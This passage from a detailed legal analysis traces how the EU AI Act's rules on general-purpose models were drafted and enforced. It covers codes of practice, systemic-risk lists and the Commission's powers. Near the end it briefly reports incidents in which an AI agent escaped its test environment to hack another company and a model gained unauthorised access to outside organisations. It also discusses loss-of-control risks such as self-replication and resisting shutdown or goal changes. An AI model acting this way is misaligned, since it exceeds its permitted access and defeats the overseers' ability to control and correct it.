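The deadline for the codes also changed. The December draft required them nine months before the duties applied. Under the dates eventually agreed, that would have been early November 2024, only three months after the Act entered into force. The adopted article set the deadline at 2 May 2025, which gave drafters nine months to write the codes and developers three months to prepare.

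The code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late but before 2 August, when the Commission could have set common rules instead. On 1 August, the AI Office and the Board published their findings that the code was adequate. If a later assessment finds that the code no longer covers the duties, the Commission can still set common rules, though it does not have to. This is because the 2 August date in Article 56(9) applies only to the condition that a code "cannot be finalised", and not to the condition that the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

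### Developers outside the code

Meta refused to sign the 2025 code, so it has to show by other means that it meets all its duties as a model provider. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to do the same for its duties on transparency and copyright.

In the 28 November draft, such a developer had to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. These could include "relevant self- or co-regulatory instruments", so a developer could presumably have cited a code agreed at the G7. On 6 December the drafters dropped that phrase and required the developer to show its alternative means "for approval of the Commission". The Council of the EU's compromise text of 26 January 2024 still had "approval", but the adopted Act has "assessment" instead.

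The word therefore changed after the political deal and before the Act was signed on 13 June 2024, most likely during the legal and linguistic revision. A notice on the text circulated by the Council of the EU shows that this revision was not complete when Parliament voted on 13 March. The corrected version came before Parliament on 24 April, and members raised no objections, according to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of 'AI Act' approved by MEPs* (2024). The revisers may have noticed that the Act has no procedure for approving a single developer's methods, and chosen a word that did not require one.

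The difference matters because "approval" suggests that the developer needs the Commission's consent. If Meta had submitted sound alternative measures and the Commission had not answered for a year, Meta would have lacked the required approval throughout that year and arguably been in breach. The Commission could also have pushed developers towards the code simply by being slow or strict about approving alternatives.

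Under the "assessment" wording, the developer has to submit its case and the Commission examines it. The developer is not in breach just because the Commission doesn't respond. If the Commission finds the measures inadequate, it has to use its enforcement powers and justify its conclusion.

Developers also lost some legal certainty when approval was replaced by assessment. They could have cited an approval later, and could probably have challenged a refusal in court. An assessment need not end in a formal decision, so a developer that does not rely on the code may not know whether the Commission considers it compliant until the Commission opens a case.

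The sentence's scope also changed. In the texts of 6 December and 26 January, the article on duties for all models required alternative means of compliance only from providers of models "with systemic risks". The drafters had probably copied the sentence from the next article. Article 53(4) of the adopted Act omits those words, as the November draft did, so a start-up whose model has no systemic risks must also show alternative means if it does not adhere to the code. Between January and June 2024, the duty became lighter for the largest developers and was extended to the rest.

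### How the Omnibus removed the power to approve codes

Both articles refer to an "approved" code, but the 2024 Act did not clearly define approval. Under the first subparagraph of Article 56(6), the AI Office and the Board assessed whether a code was adequate. Under the second, the Commission could "approve" a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act did not explain what general validity meant for a developer that had not signed the code. General validity could have made the code the only accepted way to show compliance. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treated a positive assessment as enough for signatories to rely on a code.

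The AI Omnibus then removed the power to approve codes. The four-column document of 8 May 2026 shows that this resulted from a change to an introductory line. The Commission had proposed replacing "the first subparagraph" of Article 56(6), and Parliament kept that wording, but the Council's mandate replaced "paragraph 6". The new text was almost the same in all three versions and dealt only with monitoring and assessment, so replacing the whole paragraph with it deleted the second subparagraph, which contained the approval power. The agreed column follows the Council's version, as does the published law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

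It is less clear whether the Commission had wanted to keep the power. A summary from the legislative alert service BILL lists the power as removed, and it seems to describe the Commission's proposal. But the proposal's text for Article 50(7) referred to "Article 56(6), first subparagraph", which makes sense only if Article 56(6) still had a second subparagraph. The Council may have made a deliberate choice or corrected an oversight.

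The Commission openly proposed to give up its power to approve codes for marking and labelling AI-generated content under Article 50(7), while keeping an option to assess them ("may assess"). Parliament changed "may" to "shall". The Council kept "may", but gave the Board a joint role and extended the assessment to the labelling duties of companies that use AI systems. The negotiators adopted Parliament's "shall" and the Council's wider scope, but reduced the Board's role to an opinion of which the Commission must take "utmost account".

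The Board's role also shrank in Article 56(6). It used to assess the codes for general-purpose models jointly with the AI Office. Now the Commission decides, again taking utmost account of the Board's opinion. The Commission proposed this change, and the governments, whose representatives make up the Board, left it unchanged in their own mandate. They also gave up a committee vote when the approval power was removed.

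With the deletion, a developer that refuses to sign a code no longer risks the Commission giving that code general validity. It is slightly odd that the Commission can still impose common rules on everyone if a code is inadequate, but can no longer give general validity to a good one.

The Omnibus did not amend Articles 53 and 55, which still refer to an "approved code of practice" although Article 56 no longer has an approval procedure. On a literal reading, no code could now qualify, and every signatory would have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. The sensible reading is that "approved" means "assessed as adequate", as the Commission already assumed in 2025.

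### What France, Germany and Italy obtained

The three governments had mixed success with their requests, although the Act's binding duties and two tiers might suggest that they lost.

| Request in the non-paper | Result in the Act |
|---|---|
| No statutory norms for foundation models for now | Rejected |
| No second tier | Rejected |
| Model card as the only compulsory element | Rejected, though documentation is a large part of the duties for ordinary models |
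| Codes as the main instrument | Kept, but as evidence of compliance |
| No sanctions at first | Kept for one year |
| A sanction system only after repeated breaches and an impact assessment | Rejected |
| A role for European standards | Kept, with the presumption of conformity |
| Codes based on G7 principles | Reduced to "taking into account international approaches" |
| A body to check developers | Kept and strengthened, as the AI Office |
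| Publication of suspected violations | Absent from Articles 53 to 56 |
| Rules for general-purpose systems rather than models | Largely reversed |

France, Germany and Italy lost on the most important question, whether the law itself would bind developers. The Act's duties apply even to a company that refuses to sign the code. The year without fines is also a smaller concession than it first appears. The non-paper would have left developers free of sanctions until someone decided to create a sanction system, whereas the Act ended that period on a fixed date in August 2026 and applied the duties throughout.

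They got more of what they wanted on the means of compliance. They had asked for codes and standards, which are the main ways to show compliance, and the companies that must comply help write both. Agence Europe's *AI Act member states give green light to political agreement* reports that France's finance ministry explained its support for the final deal by saying "we have been heard". Governments tend to present deals they accept as successes, so the remark proves little by itself, but the table gives it some support.

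The non-paper would have been stricter than the Act for some developers. It would have required a model card for every foundation model, including the open-source models that Article 53(2) exempts from technical documentation. The suggested contents of the card included bias studies and security testing.

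## Where the list of systemic risks was placed

The experts who drafted the code of practice had to decide which systemic risks a developer must look for, because the negotiators had not settled this in the Act's articles. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The definition in Article 3 lists only broad kinds of harm, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights. Specific dangers, including loss of control over a model and help with biological weapons, are listed in a recital, which creates no duty by itself.

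### The recital

The list was already in a recital in the 6 December draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*. One sentence gives effects that systemic risks "include", among them major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false, discriminatory "or otherwise harmful" content. A later sentence is more cautious. It lists dangers that "international approaches" had so far identified as needing attention:

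- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems in keeping a model aligned with what people want
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, sector or community

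Most of these items closely follow the code of conduct that the G7 countries had published at the end of October 2023.

The final text, in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, is nearly identical. The only substantive cut is "or otherwise harmful", so the recital no longer explicitly mentions harmful material that is lawful, true and not discriminatory. The list is open-ended, though, and a developer could not rely much on the omission.

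Because the dangers are listed in a recital, a developer does not break the Act merely by failing to test for one of them. The Commission would have to show that the danger fits the definition in Article 3, and could cite the recital as supporting evidence. This should be easy for biological weapons but is harder for discrimination, because the definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, and much weaker models also produce discriminatory outputs.

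The placement also determined who could change the list. The 6 December draft left "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks" to codes of practice, which neither Parliament nor the Council votes on, and Article 56 kept this arrangement. If the negotiators had put the list in an annex that the Commission could amend by delegated act, as they did with the criteria for designating models, Parliament and the Council could have blocked any change.

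### The first two drafts of the code

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio, were responsible for the chapter on safety and security. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
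| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Self-replication | A source of risk | A source of risk | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
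| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Conditional | To be considered |
| Privacy | Optional | To be considered | Conditional | To be considered |
| Child sexual abuse material | Open question | To be considered | Conditional | To be considered |
| Major accidents | Optional | To be considered | Conditional | To be considered |

"Compulsory" means every signatory had to assess the risk. "To be considered" means a signatory had to ask whether its model posed the risk at a systemic level, and could decide that it did not. "Conditional" applies only to the March draft, which set two tests, explained below.

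The November draft listed six compulsory risks. Signatories could choose to add others, such as large-scale surveillance. The drafters had not decided what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and asked for suggestions.

Some critics thought this list focused on the wrong dangers. In *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, warned that effort spent on the list would leave too little for risks better supported by recent evidence. It also doubted that a developer could handle those risks by examining the model alone, without considering the context in which people use it.

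The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) had five compulsory risks, but only because the drafters had merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". Discrimination stayed on the list with a fuller description, which covered models used in important automated decisions and models that pass illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products built on them. The description did not cover intentional misuse. The second list also became stricter, because signatories now had to consider its risks when looking for further systemic risks.

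In a note added to this draft, the AI Office said the lists might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" had to mean the same for all providers, "beyond Signatories of the Code". The lists stayed in the code, which contains promises by the companies that sign it, whereas guidelines would have set out the Commission's interpretation of the Act for all developers.

### What moved in March 2025

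*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, March 2025) cut the compulsory list to four risks. It moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", which also listed privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and sexual images shared without consent.

Suppose a developer's model gives lower scores to job applicants with foreign-sounding names, and hundreds of companies use it for recruitment. The November and December drafts required signatories to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination regardless of their own view of it. The March draft required this only if a signatory could reasonably foresee that its model would pose a systemic risk of such discrimination, and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The developer could have argued that the risk was not specific to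 those capabilities because older and weaker models had the same fault.

A signatory that selected a risk outside the compulsory four also no longer had to define levels of that risk in advance, including the level at which it would become unacceptable.

Manipulation remained a compulsory risk, but its description changed. The December text named election interference. The March text instead described distorting people's behaviour so that they make decisions they would not otherwise make, with significant harm on a large scale, and gave large-scale fraud as an example. A campaign to sway voters might still have met that description, but "democratic processes" now appeared only in the appendix of conditional risks.

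Loss of control kept its place and regained its original name, because respondents had found that name clearer. Its description was expanded to include self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to changes in a model's goals. This placement reversed the order that Recital 110 might suggest, since the recital names the spread of discriminatory content in its firmer first sentence and problems of control only in the sentence on international approaches.

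The drafters gave two reasons for the shorter list. They wanted to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other rules dealt better with some serious risks they had removed. They named the EU's data protection and platform laws and the AI Act's own rules on AI systems.

The first reason draws on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which contains the phrase about high-impact capabilities. The drafters' choice makes most sense if "specific to" is read loosely to include risks that advanced capabilities make substantially worse. More capable models clearly make cyberattacks more dangerous, but it is less clear that they are more biased. However, companies trust better models with more decisions, so the same bias can affect more people.

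The second reason has since weakened. The Act's high-risk rules cover recruitment software, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed them for certain systems until December 2027. Even when they apply, they will mainly bind the company that supplies the recruitment tool, which may be unable to correct a bias in someone else's model.

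### The negotiators' protest

On 25 March 2025, eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* carries the names of seven current or former members of Parliament, from the centre-right to the Greens, and of Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Spanish presidency. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", which "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", and asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

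They mainly argued that whether a model belongs in the top tier may depend on its capabilities, but once it is there, its developer must assess all the systemic risks it may pose, including risks to fundamental rights, without further tests of severity or significance. In their view, the drafters had confused the criteria for choosing models with the risks those models create. They also argued that a code could not narrow the essential rules of a law, citing case law under which only the legislature may adopt such rules.

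The March text used "shall" in requiring signatories to select any other systemic risk that met the two conditions, and under its preamble a gap in the code did not release a developer from its duties under the Act. "Entirely voluntary" is therefore an overstatement, but the drafters gave the negotiators grounds for that reading. Their explanatory note described the other risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

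The letter also weakens its case by quoting the part of the definition that names fundamental rights without the opening words, which limit systemic risk to what is "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Those words were in the 6 December draft, so the narrowing test came from the negotiators' text. Recital 110 names bias and discrimination, which supports the negotiators' account of what they intended. If they had put the sentence naming them in Article 55, the drafters could not have made discrimination conditional.

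*MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (DutchNews, 2025) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, one of the signatories, objected to the "complex maze of additional narrowing criteria". Civil society groups made a similar complaint. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2025) argued that the draft would exclude every rights risk that did not come from a model's advantage over less advanced models. This is correct for the conditional risks, but the compulsory risk of manipulation still covered the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics.

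According to a joint letter published by CDT (2025), outside assessors would therefore examine only the risks the developer had identified. A developer could also refuse to give companies building on its model any information about optional risks it had not selected. In the recruitment example, the firm selling the hiring tool might then never learn about the bias.

Not all companies wanted a shorter list. Hugging Face thought much of the March draft's work on systemic risk was heading in a positive direction, and praised its rules on evidence and on explaining release decisions. Brando Benifei, the letter's first signatory, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weaker draft. Computing's *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules* relayed a Financial Times report that officials were considering lighter duties after intense lobbying by large technology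 companies and Donald Trump. Both accounts are plausible, but neither identifies anyone who asked the drafters to move discrimination.

### The drafters' answer and the final text

The drafters do not appear to have published a direct reply to the letter. Their closest answer is a statement issued with the final code on 10 July 2025, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In it, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter called specificity to the most advanced capabilities "the core component" of the Act's definition. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They also asked the Commission to clarify that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, so they had not accepted the negotiators' reading.

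The final text nevertheless moved part of the way towards the negotiators. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, kept the four compulsory risks and added a required procedure for finding others. A signatory has to:

1. compile a list of risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic, based on the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition
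2. analyse their characteristics and possible sources
3. identify which of them are systemic risks stemming from the model

For the first step, signatories "will draw upon" a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, economic security and child sexual abuse material. The phrase "for potential consideration" is gone. In the recruitment example, the developer now has to consider discrimination and look at evidence, including known incidents with its own and similar models.

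The developer can still stop after the second step if it reasonably concludes that its model's bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because the code makes this one of three essential characteristics of a systemic risk. If it does identify a risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and decide whether that risk is acceptable. In most cases, independent evaluators must also test the model for that risk. The final code therefore ensures only that signatories consider discrimination, whereas the December draft would have required them to assess it.

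The drafters also revised the compulsory risks:

- **Loss of control.** The March draft described an inability to oversee and control models that could lead to large-scale threats or to other systemic risks. The final text describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A signatory therefore has to assess that loss itself, without first showing what disaster would follow.
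- **Manipulation.** The final text covers people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, and mentions democratic processes again. A disinformation campaign aimed at a large population now fits more easily.
- **Weapons.** In March the drafters had extended this risk from attacks to accidents. The final text keeps accidents, but a model that makes an attack more damaging must now do so "significantly".

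Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the result as a "compromise" and a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. Benifei had signed the protest in March, so the new procedure seems to have at least partly satisfied him.

The list of four compulsory risks may be hard to extend. Under the March draft's preamble, signatories would still have "to sign such updates" to the code. If that remains the practice, a company could keep its existing commitments and decline a new one on discrimination.

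### Who has signed, and what the others must assess

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews (2025) had counted 26 companies among the first to sign, and the Commission's page does not explain the difference. Signing has little effect for now on the duties of many of the smaller companies, because the safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

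xAI signed the safety chapter alone, so it has accepted the same four compulsory risks as OpenAI or Google. It accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The article does not specify which measures he meant. If he meant the risk list, his criticism is the opposite of the negotiators' complaint that the drafters had covered less than the Act required. DeepSeek and the other well-known Chinese developers are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

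A developer that has not signed the code is not bound by its list of four compulsory risks. If it supplies a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must still assess every possible risk that meets the Act's definition, but it may choose its own method. Like a signatory, it could argue that discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities. It would have to defend its procedure as well as that conclusion, whereas a signatory would have followed a procedure that the Commission and the member states' AI Board have found adequate.

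The Commission's descriptions give such a developer some guidance. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, it named four dangers that providers of the most advanced models must deal with, according to Xinhua: cyber risks, manipulation, people losing control of a model, and harm to fundamental rights. The list can't be complete, because it leaves out biological and other weapons. But the Commission was describing the duties of all such providers, signatories or not, and a company would find it hard to justify never having examined its model's effects on fundamental rights.

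## The Commission's powers to investigate and fine model developers

Only the European Commission can enforce the model developers' duties, whether or not a developer has signed the code. Its powers are in Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of the Act, and nearly all of them come from Chapter 3A in Annex II of the Council of the EU's 28 November draft. In its cover note, the Spanish presidency said that rules for general-purpose models needed a "more centralised system of oversight and enforcement". National authorities would still supervise AI systems, while a new AI Office inside the Commission would oversee models. The presidency expected the office to be the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models.

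Chapter 3A has seven articles, lettered A to G. The draft's chapter on models uses the same letters, so "Article A" here means the one on enforcement, not the one on classification.

| Step | Draft | Act | Commission or AI Office | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | B | 89 | "may" monitor | General duty to cooperate |
| Complaint by a company building on the model | B | 89 | No duty to respond | None |
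| Alert by the scientific panel | C | 90 | "may" use its powers | None |
| Structured dialogue | D, E, F | 91–93 | "may" start one | No specific duty to take part |
| Request for documents | D | 91 | "may" request | "shall" supply them |
| Evaluation | E | 92 | "may" evaluate | "shall" give access |
| Request for measures | F | 93 | "may" request | No "shall", but a possible fine for refusing |
| Fine | G | 101 | "may" impose | Can challenge it in court |

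The Commission's "may" is the same in the draft and the Act at every step. The negotiators changed the conditions attached to it.

### From a complaint to a request for documents

Article 89 gives firms that build on another developer's model the right to complain to the AI Office about that developer. For example, a small firm that sells hospitals a chatbot built on a large developer's model might find that the model often gets children's drug doses wrong, and that the developer knew this but left it out of the information it owes to such firms. The firm's complaint has to describe the facts and explain which provisions the developer has infringed, but the AI Office does not have to answer it.

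The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which set detailed rules on evaluations and fines in July 2026, slightly improved the position of a firm that files a complaint. The Commission must now let the firm comment before closing any formal proceedings that result from its complaint, but the firm has no such right if the complaint does not lead to formal proceedings.

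The scientific panel has a better chance of getting a response. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the top tier. The Commission "may" then use its powers, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*.

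The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the Commission's AI Office to evaluate each alert and decide within two weeks whether to take any measures. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to give reasons, although it must give reasons when it turns down a smaller request, for documents that the panel wants from a developer.

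An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. The Commission justified this threshold by pointing to the possible consequences for the developer. But experts are most likely to disagree when a kind of risk is new, which is also when an early warning would be most useful. A request for documents needs the support of only a third of the members, so 20 experts can at least ask the AI Office to look for evidence.

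The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests documents or access to a model, or asks the developer to take measures. The Act sets no time limit for this dialogue, and the Commission can skip it and request documents directly under Article 91 of the Act. In the hospital example, it could ask for the developer's test results on drug doses. The developer "shall supply" them and risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

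### Access to the model

Article E of the November draft gave the Commission the power to conduct "ex-post evaluations". The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, leaves out "ex-post". Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The deletion removes an argument against early evaluations, but a developer could argue that Article 92 does not apply to a model it is still using only for research, because the Act excludes research.

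The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. To investigate systemic risks in a model classified as posing them, it can run an evaluation without requesting documents first. In both cases it must consult the Board.

The negotiators also widened the access that evaluators can ask for. The November draft mentioned application programming interfaces (APIs), through which customers' software normally sends requests to a model, and other tools "enabling remote access". Article 92 drops the remote access phrase and adds "including source code". The Commission used this broader wording in its July 2026 regulation, which lets it ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to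 switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

Access to weights matters because evaluators who can only send prompts may get only refusals and never learn whether the model has a dangerous ability behind its safeguards. Under the November wording, a developer could have argued that evaluators were entitled to use the model remotely but not to obtain a copy.

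The drafters made a mistake in wording the developer's duty. The November text required developers to "provide the access requested", but Article 92(5) requires them to "supply the information requested". That wording looks copied from Article 91, and only the next sentence, on who acts for a company, mentions access. The July regulation corrects this by explicitly requiring developers to give access without undue delay.

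### Withdrawing a model

Article F of the November draft treated withdrawal as a form of risk mitigation. The Commission could ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model only if an evaluation had raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The adopted text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, keeps this condition for mitigation measures in point (b) but moves withdrawal to a separate point (c), which requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

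This small change in layout could matter a great deal in a dispute. Under the November text, the Commission needed a finding from an evaluation before it could request a withdrawal, so a developer that obstructed the evaluation would also have prevented the request. The adopted text lets the Commission request withdrawal without that finding. Read literally, point (c) would also let it ask a start-up to withdraw a model over a missing copyright policy, though a court would probably find that disproportionate.

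Point (a) lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative), but it leaves out Article 55, apparently by accident. The Commission therefore cannot use point (a) to tell a top-tier developer to secure its model against theft. It would have to carry out an evaluation first or choose a harsher response, such as a fine or a request for withdrawal.

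Article 93's omission of Article 55 probably goes back to a placeholder in the November draft. Point (a) referred to obligations "for provider of general purpose AI models", which was almost exactly the title of the chapter on duties for all models. The duties for models with systemic risk were in the next chapter. The draft article on documents named both chapters, and its final version, Article 91, cites both Articles 53 and 55. The Omnibus did not add the missing reference to Article 93.

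The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request, so the word "request" understates the obligation. A developer of a model with systemic risk can avoid a fine by offering commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission may make binding before closing the matter. If the developer breaks those commitments, the Commission can reopen proceedings.

The July 2026 regulation adds a power that is in neither the November draft nor Article 93. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a prima facie infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A developer might well challenge this power, because Article 101(6) requires the Commission to set "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fine proceedings, and it is doubtful whether that covers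 a new power to block a product.

### From "[X]%" to 3%

The November draft capped fines at "[X]%" of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the final ceiling as 3% of that turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the ceiling for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €5 million, the ceiling is three times its turnover, although the Commission has to keep the fine proportionate.

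The grounds for a fine hardly changed. The Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, fails to answer a request properly, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure.

The draft also provided that fines "should be imposed [one year] after the necessary implementing acts are published". "Should" is unusual in an article because it creates no duty. More importantly, the Commission would have controlled the starting date, because it writes the implementing acts. It published its rules on fine proceedings on 21 July 2026, so under the November wording developers could have expected no fines before 21 July 2027. The negotiators replaced this with a fixed date, 2 August 2026. The Commission's rules entered into force on 10 August, eight days after that date.

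The governments did not get implementing acts for the computing threshold, but they got them for the rules on how fines are imposed, including interim measures. A committee of national officials therefore gave its opinion on those rules, and Parliament had no veto.

Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The July regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to respond in writing, in up to 50 pages excluding annexes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 94, which has no counterpart in the November draft, also gives developers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's product surveillance law.

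Two flaws in the November draft are still in the law. The sentence that entitles signatories of a code to some credit when the Commission sets a fine lacks the verb "take". It reads "The Commission shall also into account commitments", though its meaning is clear enough. Article 101 also mentions how to set the amount of a "periodic penalty payment", which is usually a daily charge until a company complies, but does not give the Commission the power to impose one. This weakens the Commission's position against a rich developer that refuses access, because the amount the developer owes does not automatically grow with each day of delay.

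### Commission or AI Office?

In the November draft, the enforcer often appears as "[Commission/AI Office]". The brackets marked an open choice between giving tasks to the Commission as an institution and naming the new office in the law. The drafters probably inserted the alternative by search and replace, because in one recital the Commission "has established the European [Commission/AI Office]".

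If the law named the AI Office, the Commission would find it harder to pass the work to another department. But the Office would not be an independent regulator either way, because the draft placed it inside the Commission and reserved fines for the Commission itself.

The final articles use both names, "AI Office" and "Commission". The AI Office receives alerts, monitors developers, holds dialogues and conducts evaluations, while the Commission requests documents and measures and imposes fines. *Article 68h* shows that the brackets were gone from the article on alerts by February 2024.

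Article 3(47) makes this division mostly irrelevant in law. As quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, it defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and provides that references to the Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission". A developer cannot reject a request because it came from the Office instead of the Commission, or vice versa, and the Office's specialists cannot fine a company that the Commission's political leaders want to spare.

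### Exclusive power with little duty to use it

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules on models, as Article A of the draft did. A national authority that needs help with its own work "may request" that the Commission use those powers. No article obliges the Commission to open a case, and its duties in this chapter mostly concern how it proceeds once it has decided to act. For example, it must state the legal basis of any request it makes and tell the Board what it does after an alert.

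There are good reasons for this discretion. Evaluating a large model takes scarce experts and a lot of computing, and if the Commission had to investigate every complaint, the complainants would set its priorities. Discretion also lets the Commission respond proportionately. Thousands of companies may depend on a model, so a quiet correction can be better for everyone than a withdrawal. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it, but requiring the Commission to do more would not by itself give it more staff.

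But no other authority can enforce model developers' duties if the Commission is too slow or too cautious. By contrast, if Spain's authority ignores a dangerous AI system, Germany's can still act against it on the German market. Going to court is unlikely to help, because the EU courts can find a failure to act unlawful only where there was a duty to act. The Commission also makes trade and industrial policy, so it may spare a developer for reasons unrelated to the model.

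The case against discretion justifies a duty to answer, but not a duty to evaluate models or fine developers. The AI Office already has to decide on the panel's alerts within two weeks, and the negotiators could have required reasoned decisions on complaints and requests from national authorities, with a longer deadline. This would have made refusals visible while leaving the Commission free to choose its cases.

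### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a separate channel for companies that build on models.

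On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 providers (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Some letters dealt with the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data.

Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company can be fined for giving false or misleading information in response to a "simple request", but not for declining to answer. Article 91 makes no such exception, so an AI developer that ignores one of these letters risks a fine.

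Two incidents from the summer soon became the main test of these powers. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

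In October, Commission Vice-President Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security and external evaluation, among other matters. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays that by late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

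Uuk also describes an open letter by three civil society groups, joined by two members of Parliament and several researchers. They urged EU leaders to go beyond requests and use the remaining powers, including evaluations, market removal and fines. The signatories pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those claims. Article 92 already gives the Commission the legal power to do so, but the Commission also needs people who can run the tests.

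On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, a request for measures or a fine against any model developer by then.

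Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The companies have one possible defence in the exclusion for research, if the models were still in testing and not yet on the market. If a model was already on sale in the EU, that defence would not apply, and the Commission could ask whether the developer had assessed the risk of losing control of it, secured it adequately and reported the incident without undue delay, as Article 55 requires.

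## The 2026 change in who supervises systems built on a developer's own model

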